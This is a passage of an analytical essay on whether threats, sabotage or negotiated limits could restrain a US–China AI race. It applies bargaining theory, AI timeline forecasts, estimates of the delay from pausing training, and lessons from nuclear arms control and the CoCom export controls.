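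Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given under a 4% chance of as much AI-driven acceleration as METR's report implied. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasts that move this much in a year could move back, and they depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can yet check. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) altered the group's model so that AI learns more slowly which research results have real value. That one change delays the date for AI that beats top experts from June 2027 to February 2029, a difference of 20 months, which is as long as the final stretch of the Iran talks.

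Some evidence supports the assumption of slower progress. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. AI seems to improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, and few such checks exist in diplomacy and military planning.

### Why a fast shift is hard to bargain over

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states ever fight, since both could avoid the costs of war by agreeing in advance on its likely result. One of his answers concerns a state that is growing stronger. It would promise to treat its rival generously later in return for peace now, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it is stronger. The declining state can foresee this and may prefer to fight while its odds are still good. Robert Powell generalized the argument in *War as a Commitment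 Problem* (2006), tracing several explanations of war to a large and rapid shift in power.

A simplified version of the condition shows why speed matters. Call the declining state's chance of winning a war today q₁, its chance at the next opportunity to renegotiate q₂, and the cost of fighting c. Let s be the share of the disputed stakes that a state enjoys before that next opportunity. The most its rival can offer is everything until then, followed by a division that reflects their new strength. The declining state fights if

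$$q_1 - c > s + (1-s)\,q_2$$

Say the stakes are worth 100 points, the declining state would win today with a chance of 60%, and fighting costs it 15. Fighting is then worth 45. If the two states can renegotiate every year and the next year accounts for 10 of the 100 points, the result depends on how far the state's chances fall in that year:

- If they fall to 50%, peace is worth up to 10 + 0.9 × 50 = 55, so there is a bargain that both states prefer to war.
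- If they fall to 20%, peace is worth at most 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28, so the declining state fights.

The bargain fails if the declining state's chance of winning a war drops by more than about 21 percentage points in a year. Fearon assumed that the rising state would demand more later, which makes war even more likely. But the bargain holds if the chance falls from 60% to 20% over eight years, because five points a year is well under the limit.

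Slow diplomacy makes the problem worse because it can cause a fight that faster talks would prevent. If the chances fall by 16 points a year, two states that can strike a new bargain every year will stay at peace. If a new bargain takes two and a half years, as SALT I did, the chances will have fallen by 40 points before the next one. About 23 of the 100 points at stake come within that time, so peace is worth at most 23 + 0.77 × 20, or about 38, which is less than the 45 from fighting.

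War between nuclear powers would reduce the declining state's payoff by far more than 15 points. If the reduction were 55, fighting would be worth only 5, less than the 10 that the rising state could hand over in the first year, so the declining state would keep the peace even if it expected to lose everything afterward. This helps explain why preventive wars are so rare, but the threat of nuclear retaliation isn't the only reason. The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear program in the 1940s, before Moscow had a bomb to retaliate with.

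The losses from sabotage might be small enough to tempt a state that would never start such a war. The inequality applies to sabotage if q₁ is the share the state keeps when the attack stops the shift for good, and c is the state's losses from the attack, including the risk of escalation. A verified halt would also stop the shift, without an attack. The theory therefore implies that both states have a strong reason to want limits on AI, and it explains why an unverified promise wouldn't be enough.

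An agreement can remove the danger only if inspectors notice cheating before it changes the balance much. To give other governments time to respond, the 2015 Iran deal lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough uranium for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. If AI research doubles in speed, inspectors have half as long to notice the same amount of forbidden progress.

### Not knowing how close the rival is

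Fearon's argument takes the shift in power as given. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro treat it as the result of a state's decision to invest in a weapon, which its rival may or may not see. If the rival can see the investment clearly and could stop it without unacceptable losses, the threat of attack deters the state from investing, so power doesn't shift and there is no war. If the investment is hard to see, the state may invest anyway, hoping to avoid detection, and the rival may attack on suspicion. Debs and Monteiro apply this to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which the United States attacked on suspicion of weapons programs that Iraq no longer had.

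Some AI investment is visible enough for Debs and Monteiro's peaceful case. Satellite images show large data centers, but not better algorithms or AI's own contribution to research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR and Anthropic researchers had that evidence and were still unsure how to interpret much of it, and a foreign government without good spies would know less than they did.

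Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), studied a rival that sees the effort and progress of a nuclear program imperfectly. The rival's decision to attack depends on how close it believes the program is to success. If success looks distant, war isn't worthwhile yet, because the program may fail or the two sides may make a deal.

To illustrate this with the earlier numbers, suppose a strike that ends the program means a loss of 15 points, the program's success means a loss of 40, and either loss counts 10% less if it comes a year later. Waiting a year and then striking is better than striking now if the chance that the program succeeds during that year is below about 7%. With nuclear weapons, that chance can stay very low for years while the rival builds its plants, which leaves time for talks. With AI, it could rise from negligible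 to overwhelming between two intelligence reports, as the AI Futures Project's revision suggests. If a government took the group's new forecast as the chance of a decisive shift, its estimate would already be far above 7%.

However, AI that beats experts at most tasks may not enable a state to dominate another nuclear power. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may judge its effect on the balance of power very differently. They add that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. A threatened government would decide whether to launch a preventive strike based on its own estimate of AI's effect on the balance of power, which could be badly wrong.

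### Why power may shift more slowly than AI improves

Hendrycks and Khoja expect fully automated AI research to take months or years to reach superintelligence, whereas David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, had suggested days or weeks. If it takes months or years, a state that had prepared its sabotage in advance could probably carry it out in time. A few months would still be too short to negotiate limits from scratch, so their hope that deterrence will develop into verification depends on governments starting negotiations well before automated research begins.

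Leads in AI may also be short because rivals copy each other. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. In the example above, theft might keep the declining state's chances from falling below 50%, and a bargain would then remain possible. But stolen models help less if the victim has many more chips to run them on. Copying could also come too late if automated research turns a small lead into dominance, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect.

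The most persuasive reason to expect a slower shift is that inventions take time to add to a state's power. In 1946 the United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb but only about nine bombs. States still have to test new weapons, manufacture them and train people to use them, and AI can speed up some of these steps more than others. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who aren't especially worried about AI expect human-level systems soon but a slow transformation of the physical world. If it takes five years to turn a superhuman AI's research into better missile defenses, a 40-point loss comes at eight points a year, and the two states can keep adjusting their bargain.

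This wouldn't apply to cyberattacks, which need no factories. It also wouldn't help a government that expects to lose control of events as soon as its rival has the model, well before the rival has the weapons. So the pace of the shift depends on which military use of AI comes first, and a government could reasonably worry about hacking within months and about threats to its submarines over a decade.

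### What a delay is worth

Sabotage is supposed to gain time, and Anthropic recently gave forecasters a chance to estimate how much time is gained by delaying one training run. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, argued for slowing down enough to handle the risks and disclosed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The passage, which StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, calls the delay "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies and Chinese models seldom trail them by more than a year.

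Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the six-week delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The effect is small because staff and existing models keep finding better methods while the large run waits, and the run then benefits from them. A company that delays for six weeks can therefore lose much of its commercial lead while postponing dangerous capabilities by less than a week.

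Covert damage to one training run would have much the same effect, provided the developer kept its chips and its researchers. Forecasters estimate longer setbacks for measures that affect the research itself:

| Measure | Estimated setback |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for research | About 2 weeks for the superhuman researcher (Lifland) |
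| Waiting 60–90 days before using each new model for research | About 2 months for the superhuman researcher, 3.5–5 months for AI that beats top experts (Lifland) |
| Capping the share of computing power used to make models more capable at 15% | About a year for the point at which AI progress starts to run away |

The last estimate comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), whose example company spends 64% of its computing power on such research before the cap. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives a figure similar to Lifland's for a waiting period, but it uses the same group's model, so the two results aren't independent. All of these estimates assume very fast progress, and a lost training run would probably matter more if research were less automated.

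An open strike that destroyed a company's data centers would resemble the cap more than the six-week delay, because it would take away the chips used for research. But the attacker would have to hit several companies. If American companies are only a few months apart, destroying the leader's entire project would set the country back by only that much. China may also have more than one laboratory able to continue.

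Delay alone is therefore a poor reason for a risky attack. The state in the earlier example keeps 60 points if power stays as it is and 20 once its rival succeeds. Delaying that loss by a year gains it about 4 points, and a three-day delay gains a few hundredths of a point. If an attack loses the state 15 points, it must delay the rival by about four and a half years to be worthwhile, unless it brings a lasting agreement or ends the project permanently. The state can repeat the attack, but each time it must again accept the losses and the risk of war.

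The comparison supports negotiated rules over one-sided sabotage, at least for states that can verify them. A waiting period or compute cap that bound both countries would slow both, so neither would need to fear that the other would gain from the delay. Lifland would have the United States pause first, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls, so China would have to judge whether American restraint was meant to last.

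### Which nuclear findings depend on time

The findings on imposed sanctions depend most on how fast AI progresses. A success rate compiled from episodes that lasted several years is little guide to what sanctions could achieve before the end of 2027. If the slower forecasts are right, the rate is more relevant, and sanctions begun now could still affect a later round of talks. Miller's finding that a standing threat of sanctions deters states from starting a nuclear program depends less on speed, because the threat works before a program exists, but the leading AI projects have already started.

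The calendar time that nuclear programs lost to strikes and sabotage also can't be used to estimate delays in AI. When a nuclear program lost a year, it mostly stood still for that year, whereas AI research continues during a six-week gap before a training run. A delay estimate for AI has to come from AI research, and it will go out of date whenever automation increases.

Threats can work fast. The Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its missiles from Cuba within two weeks of Kennedy learning about them, so speed alone is no reason to discard the findings on compellence from studies of crises. Pauly's argument about assurance also applies at any speed, since a state that expects to be punished even if it complies won't comply, whether it has a week or a decade. But a rapid shift in power makes assurance harder, because the state promising not to punish may soon be strong enough to break its promise.

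Attacks also damage inspection quickly. Inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium within days of the June 2025 strikes, and months later they still couldn't account for it. In a fast AI race, a rival might make its next advance before governments could restore inspectors' access.

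## The small number of past arms agreements

In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. The count covers any written deal in which actual or potential enemies restrained their armed forces, so it includes demilitarized zones, worldwide bans such as the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Treaty of Versailles, which the winners of the First World War imposed on Germany. Most of these agreements provide little evidence about whether threats would help the United States and China limit AI.

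### From 225 to a handful

Agreements that winners imposed on losers are the easiest to exclude. Vaynman and Volpe keep them in their data but warn that the gap in power may explain the result far better than the technology does. Hotlines, buffer zones and deals between smaller states can also be excluded because they didn't limit the weapons of rival great powers. The table shows how the count narrows from there.

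| Agreements | Number | Examples | Debatable cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All written arms control agreements since 1713 | About 225 | Treaty of Versailles, Egypt–Israel peace treaty, Non-Proliferation Treaty | Deals between states on good terms |
| Limits that rival great powers accepted on their own weapons, without one having just defeated the other | About 24 | Washington Naval Treaty (1922), SALT I, New START | American–Russian treaties of the 1990s, when the two were hardly rivals |
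| Those that limited development as well as deployment | 3 to 10 | Biological Weapons Convention, Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, Chemical Weapons Convention | Bans on nuclear tests or missile flight tests |
| Those reached under an explicit threat | 0 to 2 | None under a threat of attack, sabotage or sanctions | ABM and INF treaties, if a threat to build more weapons counts |

Limits on development are the closest match for AI, because most proposals are meant to stop a capability before anyone has it. But it isn't always clear what counts as such a limit. A test ban makes a new warhead harder to perfect, though scientists can still design it. The ABM Treaty barred both superpowers from developing space-based missile defenses, but in 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading that would have allowed much of that work.

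The Biological Weapons Convention has the clearest wording, since it forbids its members to develop such weapons at all. However, the United States had renounced its own in 1969, three years before the convention opened for signature, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program after signing. The convention still has no inspection system, which an essay in War on the Rocks attributes partly to ordinary disputes over trade secrets, biodefense and export controls. A researcher could reasonably record the convention as a success, because great powers signed it, or as a failure, because it didn't restrain the Soviet Union.

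The last row depends on what counts as a threat. During the SALT I talks, the Nixon administration told Congress that it needed a missile defense program to bargain with, and the ABM Treaty followed. That was a threat to build something, but there is no clear case of a great power accepting a limit on developing a weapon because a rival threatened to attack, sabotage or sanction its program, which is the kind of case a plan like MAIM would need.

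Counting agreements also treats them all as equally valuable. Cameron, a historian of the SALT talks, recalls that in 1985 Schelling thought arms control had "gone off the tracks" since the early 1970s. Schelling wanted agreements to prevent war, and a treaty can cut missile numbers without making war less likely.

### Why two dozen cases are fewer than they look

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, take nuclear arms control as their guide partly because it offers the longest record of rival superpowers building verifiable agreements. But that record comes mostly from one rivalry, since about 20 of the two dozen great-power agreements involved both Washington and Moscow.

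The same people and ideas also recur across these treaties. Paul Nitze helped negotiate SALT I and later led the American team in the first INF talks. The INF Treaty's inspection rules became a model for the 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons. Each success made the next one easier, so they aren't separate tests of whether rivals can agree.

By a standard statistical formula, n related cases contain about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. If the correlation is 0.5, the 20 treaties are equivalent to about two independent cases, and if it is 0.2, to about four. Nobody knows the true correlation, but it would have to be very close to zero for the treaties to provide nearly as much information as 20 independent cases.

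The agreements have also tended to collapse together. The Trump administration withdrew from the INF Treaty and from the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023). The administration also declined to support a full five-year extension of New START, which capped each side's deployed long-range warheads at 1,550. Presidents Biden and Putin extended that treaty in 2021, but it expired in February 2026. None of the treaties that capped American and Russian nuclear missiles is still in force. It would be a mistake to count these endings as independent failures, or the signings as independent successes.

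Lists of signed treaties also omit failed negotiations. Kreps partly addressed this in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* by compiling a data set of agreements that states had proposed since 1945, whether or not they signed them. The data set still omits rivalries in which nobody proposed an agreement.

In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) explains why many talks never begin. Leaders may not think that going without an agreement is bad enough to worry about, and the superpowers were convinced only after the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders also fear that if they look eager to negotiate, the rival will demand concessions in some other dispute. A Russian official who wanted new nuclear limits, for instance, would have to overcome colleagues who would rather hold back agreement as a bargaining chip over Ukraine. If Weisiger is right, a threat could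 discourage talks even when both sides want limits, because the threatened government would look weak if it proposed talks.

To include the rivalries without talks, a researcher needs a list of rivalries, and the available lists differ. The *CBM Dataset Manual*, a guide to data on confidence-building measures, mentions one list with 173 rivalries since 1816 and another with 290. If 40 rivalries had produced an agreement, the success rate would be 23% on the shorter list and 14% on the longer one. The rate would also depend on what counts as an agreement.

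Studies limited to signed agreements can instead examine why some agreements last. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* compares 22 agreements since the First World War and finds that national limits between rival great powers were more likely to fail. This finding is discouraging for AI, but it rests on few cases. The study sorts them by four yes-or-no conditions, which can combine in 16 ways, so each combination has fewer than one and a half cases on average.

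### One agreement in five

Of the five widely used, hard-to-distinguish technologies in Vaynman and Volpe's data, only biotechnology led to an agreement. With so few cases, the true chance of an agreement on technologies like this could be far above or below 20%.

Suppose that before looking at the cases, we consider every possible rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. Each rate θ then gains or loses credibility according to how well it predicts what happened. The chance of one success and four failures is proportional to

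$$\theta(1-\theta)^4$$

The average of all the rates, weighted this way, is (1 + 1) / (5 + 2), or about 29%. The middle 95% of the distribution runs from about 4% to 64%. So the five cases suggest that a rate of agreement near 100% is unlikely for such technologies, but we can't infer much else from them.

Small changes in the coding move the result a good deal:

| Coding | Expected rate | 95% interval |
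|---|---|---|
| One agreement in five | 29% | 4% to 64% |
| The biological weapons ban counts as a failure | 14% | 0.4% to 46% |
| Motor vehicles don't count, because nobody had much reason to limit them | 33% | 5% to 72% |

The estimate also depends on the starting assumption. Someone who began by expecting one agreement in ten, with as much confidence as ten earlier cases would justify, would estimate 13% instead of 29%.

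We know less than even the interval from 4% to 64% suggests. The calculation treats the five technologies as independent draws from a single population that includes AI. But the same few governments dominated most of the talks, and the periods covered range from 14 years for recent drones to 135 for motor vehicles. Space technology counts as one failure, although the superpowers held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons. The calculation also estimates only the rate of agreement, not how threats change that rate.

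### The INF Treaty

People who think pressure produces agreements often point to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO responded on December 12, 1979, with its dual-track decision. The United States would station 108 Pershing II missile launchers and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe while the allies pursued arms control. The introduction to a published translation of the NATO communiqué describes the decision as a threat to deploy the missiles from 1983 unless the Soviet Union had stopped stationing SS-20s by then.

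The plan gave Moscow a demand, a deadline and a way to avoid the consequences, but it failed at first. Talks began in November 1981. The next summer Nitze and the Soviet negotiator, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods, but neither government accepted it. The planned deployment set off some of the largest protests of the Cold War in Western Europe. When the West German parliament approved the deployment in November 1983, the Soviet Union broke off the talks, as Wikipedia's *NATO Double-Track Decision* recounts.

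Negotiations resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. He and Reagan signed the treaty on December 8, 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

Some historians credit Reagan's strategy of building up American strength. *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (Leffler, 2018) summarizes their case, which relies on two presidential directives from 1982 and 1983 about containing Soviet expansion and encouraging change inside the Soviet empire. Moscow's response to the American offer also supports their case. In 1981 Reagan proposed that neither side have any intermediate-range missiles. Moscow refused when the United States had none in place, but accepted much the same terms after the Americans had deployed hundreds.

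Leffler himself emphasizes reassurance. In his account, Reagan's goodwill, eagerness to negotiate and dislike of nuclear weapons persuaded Gorbachev that concessions would be safe. Many of Reagan's own advisers distrusted Gorbachev and disdained the president's hope of abolishing nuclear weapons. If Leffler is right, assurance worked in this treaty where the threat alone had not.

Other explanations give more weight to changes in the Soviet Union. Suri's *Explaining the End of the Cold War* credits leaders on both sides together with economic and social change. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops with no Western cuts in return. He might therefore have given up the SS-20s under much less pressure.

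The treaty also needed inspections that both sides could tolerate. Coe and Vaynman found that Soviet political leaders came to see their military's objections to inspectors mainly as a way to hide waste and incompetence. Inspections might embarrass the generals but would have little effect on the balance of power.

These explanations are compatible, and some American officials deliberately used both pressure and reassurance. Kieninger describes how Secretary of State George Shultz, who liked to say that "trust is the coin of the realm," combined deterrence with steady dialogue.

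The American missiles began arriving in 1983, but Soviet terms changed substantially only under a new leader, which suggests that pressure alone was not enough. Still, the deployment probably shaped the bargain, because it's hard to see how the two governments could have traded away both sides' missiles if only one side had any. It is unclear whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a similar limit without the deployment.

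The closest AI equivalent to the INF case would be a US threat to speed up its own projects unless China accepted limits. Because NATO never threatened to destroy the SS-20s or the factories that made them, the case is better evidence about racing as a bargaining tactic than about sabotage.

### When doubt helps

On September 10, 1987, Reagan's advisers argued over how much verification to demand and couldn't agree on whether the new Soviet leaders intended to keep to arms limits. Soviet leaders also had reasons to wonder about Reagan. A Soviet memo from late 1986 discussed his falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the midterm elections. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the treaty possible.

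In Vaynman's theory, uncertainty about a rival can lead to arms agreements, although political scientists usually treat uncertainty as a cause of war. A government won't sign a treaty if it is sure its rival will cheat, and doesn't need one if it is sure its rival will behave. Political change on the other side, such as a new leader or mass protests, can unsettle either belief. Governments that had relied on an informal understanding then hedge by putting it in writing, with light monitoring. Those that had expected cheating become willing to risk an agreement if it includes intrusive inspections.

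In an invented example of the second path, an agreement is worth 10 to a state if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 8 with inspectors in place and 40 without them. A state that thinks cheating is 90% likely expects to lose 6.2 even with inspectors, so it refuses. If the rival gets a new leader and the estimate falls to 50%, the agreement is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = +1 with inspectors and −15 without them. The state is now willing to sign an agreement that includes inspectors, though it still doesn't trust its rival.

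Vaynman tested an earlier version of the theory in a 2014 dissertation, using agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. In an analysis that controlled for other influences, leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely. The book adds case studies of Egypt and Israel and of India and Pakistan. In explaining the 2015 Iran deal, Vaynman emphasizes the new leadership that took office in Tehran in 2013.

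But leadership changes are much more common than treaties. Yuri Andropov became Soviet leader in 1982 and Konstantin Chernenko in 1984, and neither change led to an agreement. Doubt seems to create an opportunity for agreement that governments often don't use. The subject of the doubt also matters. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, a state that can't see whether its rival is building a weapon may attack on suspicion. The uncertainty Vaynman describes is about whether the rival would want to cheat on a deal. A government could easily have both doubts about a foreign AI project.

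Coercion could widen or narrow this opening. A threat of sabotage may convince the target that the other side is hostile and would abuse any agreement, and move its estimate back toward 90%. But economic pressure can contribute to political change, as Hufbauer thought the sanctions on Iran had done before the 2013 election. A government hoping for such a change would need to have an offer ready when it came.

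Rivalry may also matter less for China and the United States than it did for the countries in the nuclear record. Risse (2025), in *Interstate rivalry, major power status, and state support for arms control*, combined UN General Assembly votes with a hand coding of 1,178 resolutions adopted since the Cold War. Smaller states supported arms control less when they had a major power as a rival, but Risse found no such pattern among major powers. The explanation is that major powers can shape the rules in their favor, so a smaller rival expects to bear most of the restrictions.

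Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran are all smaller states that faced a major power. Some of their resistance may have come from that position, and China wouldn't necessarily resist as they did. But a government gives up very little by voting for a UN resolution, and Risse's data can't show whether a major power that votes for arms control would accept inspectors.

### What a few cases can settle

A single well-documented case can refute a claim that something always or never happens. The INF Treaty shows that rivals can give up modern weapons and let each other's inspectors in, and that a military buildup doesn't always prevent an agreement. The Soviet walkout from arms talks in 1983 counters the claim that pressure always makes a rival negotiate. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman 2021) criticizes both optimists who forget that arms control has drawbacks and pessimists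 who overstate the obstacles, and a few good counterexamples are enough to challenge either view.

Historians can also use a few cases to test a mechanism, if the records are good. For instance, if the Pershing missiles changed Soviet policy, the Politburo's papers should show its members weighing the danger from the missiles when they changed their terms. If reassurance mattered more, the papers should show them becoming less afraid of Reagan. Historians can check these predictions within one negotiation, without comparing it to dozens of others. If they find that a mechanism operated once, it is worth looking for in an AI dispute.

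Five cases are too few to estimate the size of an effect precisely. Suppose two of the five developers of hard-to-distinguish, widely used technologies had faced threats, and the one agreement came from those two. With uniform priors, the estimate would be that threats raise the chance of an agreement by 30 percentage points. But the 95% interval would run from a 26-point reduction to an 80-point increase, with a one-in-seven chance that threats made agreement less likely.

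To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50%, a researcher would need about 90 independent negotiations under threat and another 90 without one. In three centuries, rival great powers have signed about two dozen agreements to limit their own weapons.

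## Which past cases AI rivalry most resembles

An American threat meant to make China accept limits on AI would belong to several groups of past cases. Nuclear-armed states that made military threats got everything they demanded 20% of the time, and sanctions between antagonistic states succeeded in 18% of episodes. But when senders threatened sanctions and never imposed them, nine of 11 threats (82%) succeeded. Some of this spread comes from different definitions of success, but even with a single definition, a forecaster would have to decide which group of cases to start from.

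This is the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out, and its base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. The Victorian logician John Venn illustrated the problem with invented numbers. In his example, nine in ten English people who move to Madeira get sicker, but nine in ten people with tuberculosis who move there get better. Both statistics can be true, but together they don't settle whether an English person with tuberculosis should go. Larger samples wouldn't help unless they included English people with tuberculosis.

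The philosopher Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the difficulty affects every account of probability that is informative enough to guide a decision, not only those that define probability as a frequency. He thinks part of the puzzle disappears once we accept that a probability is always relative to some condition. The Englishman has one chance of recovery given his nationality and another given his illness, and neither is simply "his" chance. But he still has to decide which one to act on.

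### How leaders choose

Political leaders seldom use statistics to decide which past cases resemble their own. In 1965, while deciding whether to send large forces to Vietnam, President Lyndon Johnson wrote himself a note that began "To give in = another Munich." He meant the 1938 conference at which Britain conceded part of Czechoslovakia to Hitler. George Ball, a senior State Department official, instead compared the situation to France's 1954 defeat in Vietnam and advised Johnson to stay out.

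The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied these decisions in his book *Analogies at War*. His later *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) explains that an analogy comes with ready answers about how high the stakes are, what to do and whether that will work. It also draws attention away from the differences between the two cases. The Munich analogy has another weakness, which is that it depends on the untestable claim that a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler.

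Leaders tend to pick analogies for their "superficial similarities" to the present, according to a book that Hornstein's *Afghanistanization* (2021) applies to the Obama administration. USIP's *The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today's U.S.-China Rivalry* gives the example of Taiwan, which looks like Cuba in 1962 because each island lies about 90 miles from a great power and relies on that power's main rival. But Beijing's priority is to unify Taiwan with China, and Washington had no such claim on Cuba.

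People also tend to name AI proposals after famous institutions and projects. Hatz lists an atomic energy agency for AI, a Manhattan Project for AI and a CERN for AI, named after Europe's shared physics laboratory. The names make the proposals easy to remember, but they are not evidence that AI resembles the earlier cases in the ways that matter.

### Four tests

A class of past cases deserves weight in a forecast about coercion to the extent that it passes four tests:

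1. Pressure worked through the same mechanism. A government that gives way because its economy is suffering is a poor guide to one that expects saboteurs to wreck its project.
2. The moderators were similar, especially the balance of power, civilian use, private ownership, ease of inspection and speed of change.
3. There are enough cases, and they are reasonably independent of each other.
4. Whoever chose the cases did so before looking at how they ended.

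An analyst can easily fail the fourth test without noticing. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks with Beijing but warns against letting them drift toward enforceable limits, because talks also led to the Washington Naval Treaty, which Japan later abandoned, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated. A supporter of limits who cited the INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention instead would be just as selective. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) more sensibly looks for lessons in both successes and failures.

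Researchers usually limit hindsight in choosing cases by writing a rule for inclusion and then counting every case that meets it, as Sechser did for military threats. This can't remove hindsight completely, because anyone who knows enough history to write a sensible rule already knows how the famous cases ended.

| Past cases | Part of AI rivalry they fit | Same mechanism? | Similar moderators? | Number of cases | Chosen without regard to outcome? |
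|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compellence in the nuclear age | A demand to halt a running project | Partly | Mostly not | 210 military threats; 10 nuclear ones | Yes, in the main data sets |
| Strikes on weapons programs | Sabotage of a data center | For the damage, not for threats | Mostly not | Few | Mostly, but secret sabotage is missing |
| Nonproliferation sanctions | Economic pressure with a demand attached | Largely | No, since most targets were weak | Few | No, since deterred states are missing |
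| Technology embargoes (CoCom) | Chip export controls | Yes | Some | 1 or 2 | No |
| 1922 naval treaty | A mutual cap on the largest training runs | Partly | Some | 1, or a few with later naval talks | No |
| Anti-satellite and cyber weapons | Limits on military AI | Unclear | Yes | 2 technologies | Mostly |
| Biological weapons | A ban on a dangerous capability | No | Largely | 1 treaty | No |
| General-purpose technologies | Adoption of AI across the economy | No | Yes | Several, but no arms talks | No |

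None of the eight classes of past cases passes every test. The classes with the most cases differ from AI rivalry in the conditions that change the effect of coercion, while those that resemble it more closely contain only one or two cases or involve no coercion.

### What the nuclear classes fit

Cases of compellence in the nuclear age are the best guide to whether China or the United States would halt an AI project because the other demanded it. They predict that full compliance would be uncommon, and that a threat would work better if the target believed complying would end the pressure. The record of strikes applies to what happens after an attack, and it predicts some delay and a loss of inspection. Nonproliferation sanctions are the best match for pressure on a country that depends on the country imposing them. Their record predicts more success in discouraging new projects than in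 ending existing ones, which would make sanctions more useful against an American ally than against China.

The nuclear record also includes cases that have little to do with threats between rivals. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an interest in stopping the bomb from spreading further. The closest AI equivalent would be an agreement between the United States and China to keep dangerous models away from everyone else. That may be easier to reach than a limit on their own projects, and neither country would have to coerce the other.

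### CoCom

The longest attempt to hold back a rival great power's technology began in 1949, when the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It grew to 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. Their officials met in Paris to agree on lists of goods, such as computers, telecommunications equipment and advanced machine tools, they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty, so each government enforced the lists itself. A sister body, ChinCom, applied a stricter embargo to China to punish it for its part in the Korean War. CoCom closed in 1994.

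Analysts disagree about whether the Western embargo on the Soviet Union succeeded. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, write that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", though they describe enforcement as its great weakness. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, are more doubtful. The Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival for four decades, so the embargo failed if it was meant to prevent that. If it was meant only to keep the West ahead, it probably helped.

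American officials tried to measure how much export controls had added to the country's technological lead over the Soviet Union. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to an American lead in electronics of two to five years. In the 1980s the department calculated, partly from documents supplied by a Soviet defector, that Soviet efforts to acquire Western technology had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The two estimates cover slightly different things, but they are still hard to reconcile. If the size of the lead was this uncertain, nobody could have known with much precision how many years of it came from CoCom.

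The Soviet Union got around the embargo mainly by spying and smuggling. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB officers had orders to steal technology, and a CIA official said intelligence operations had supplied some 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Other equipment came from willing sellers. Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had refused earlier requests but, according to Lind and Mastanduno, changed its mind when it learned that French companies were selling similar machines.

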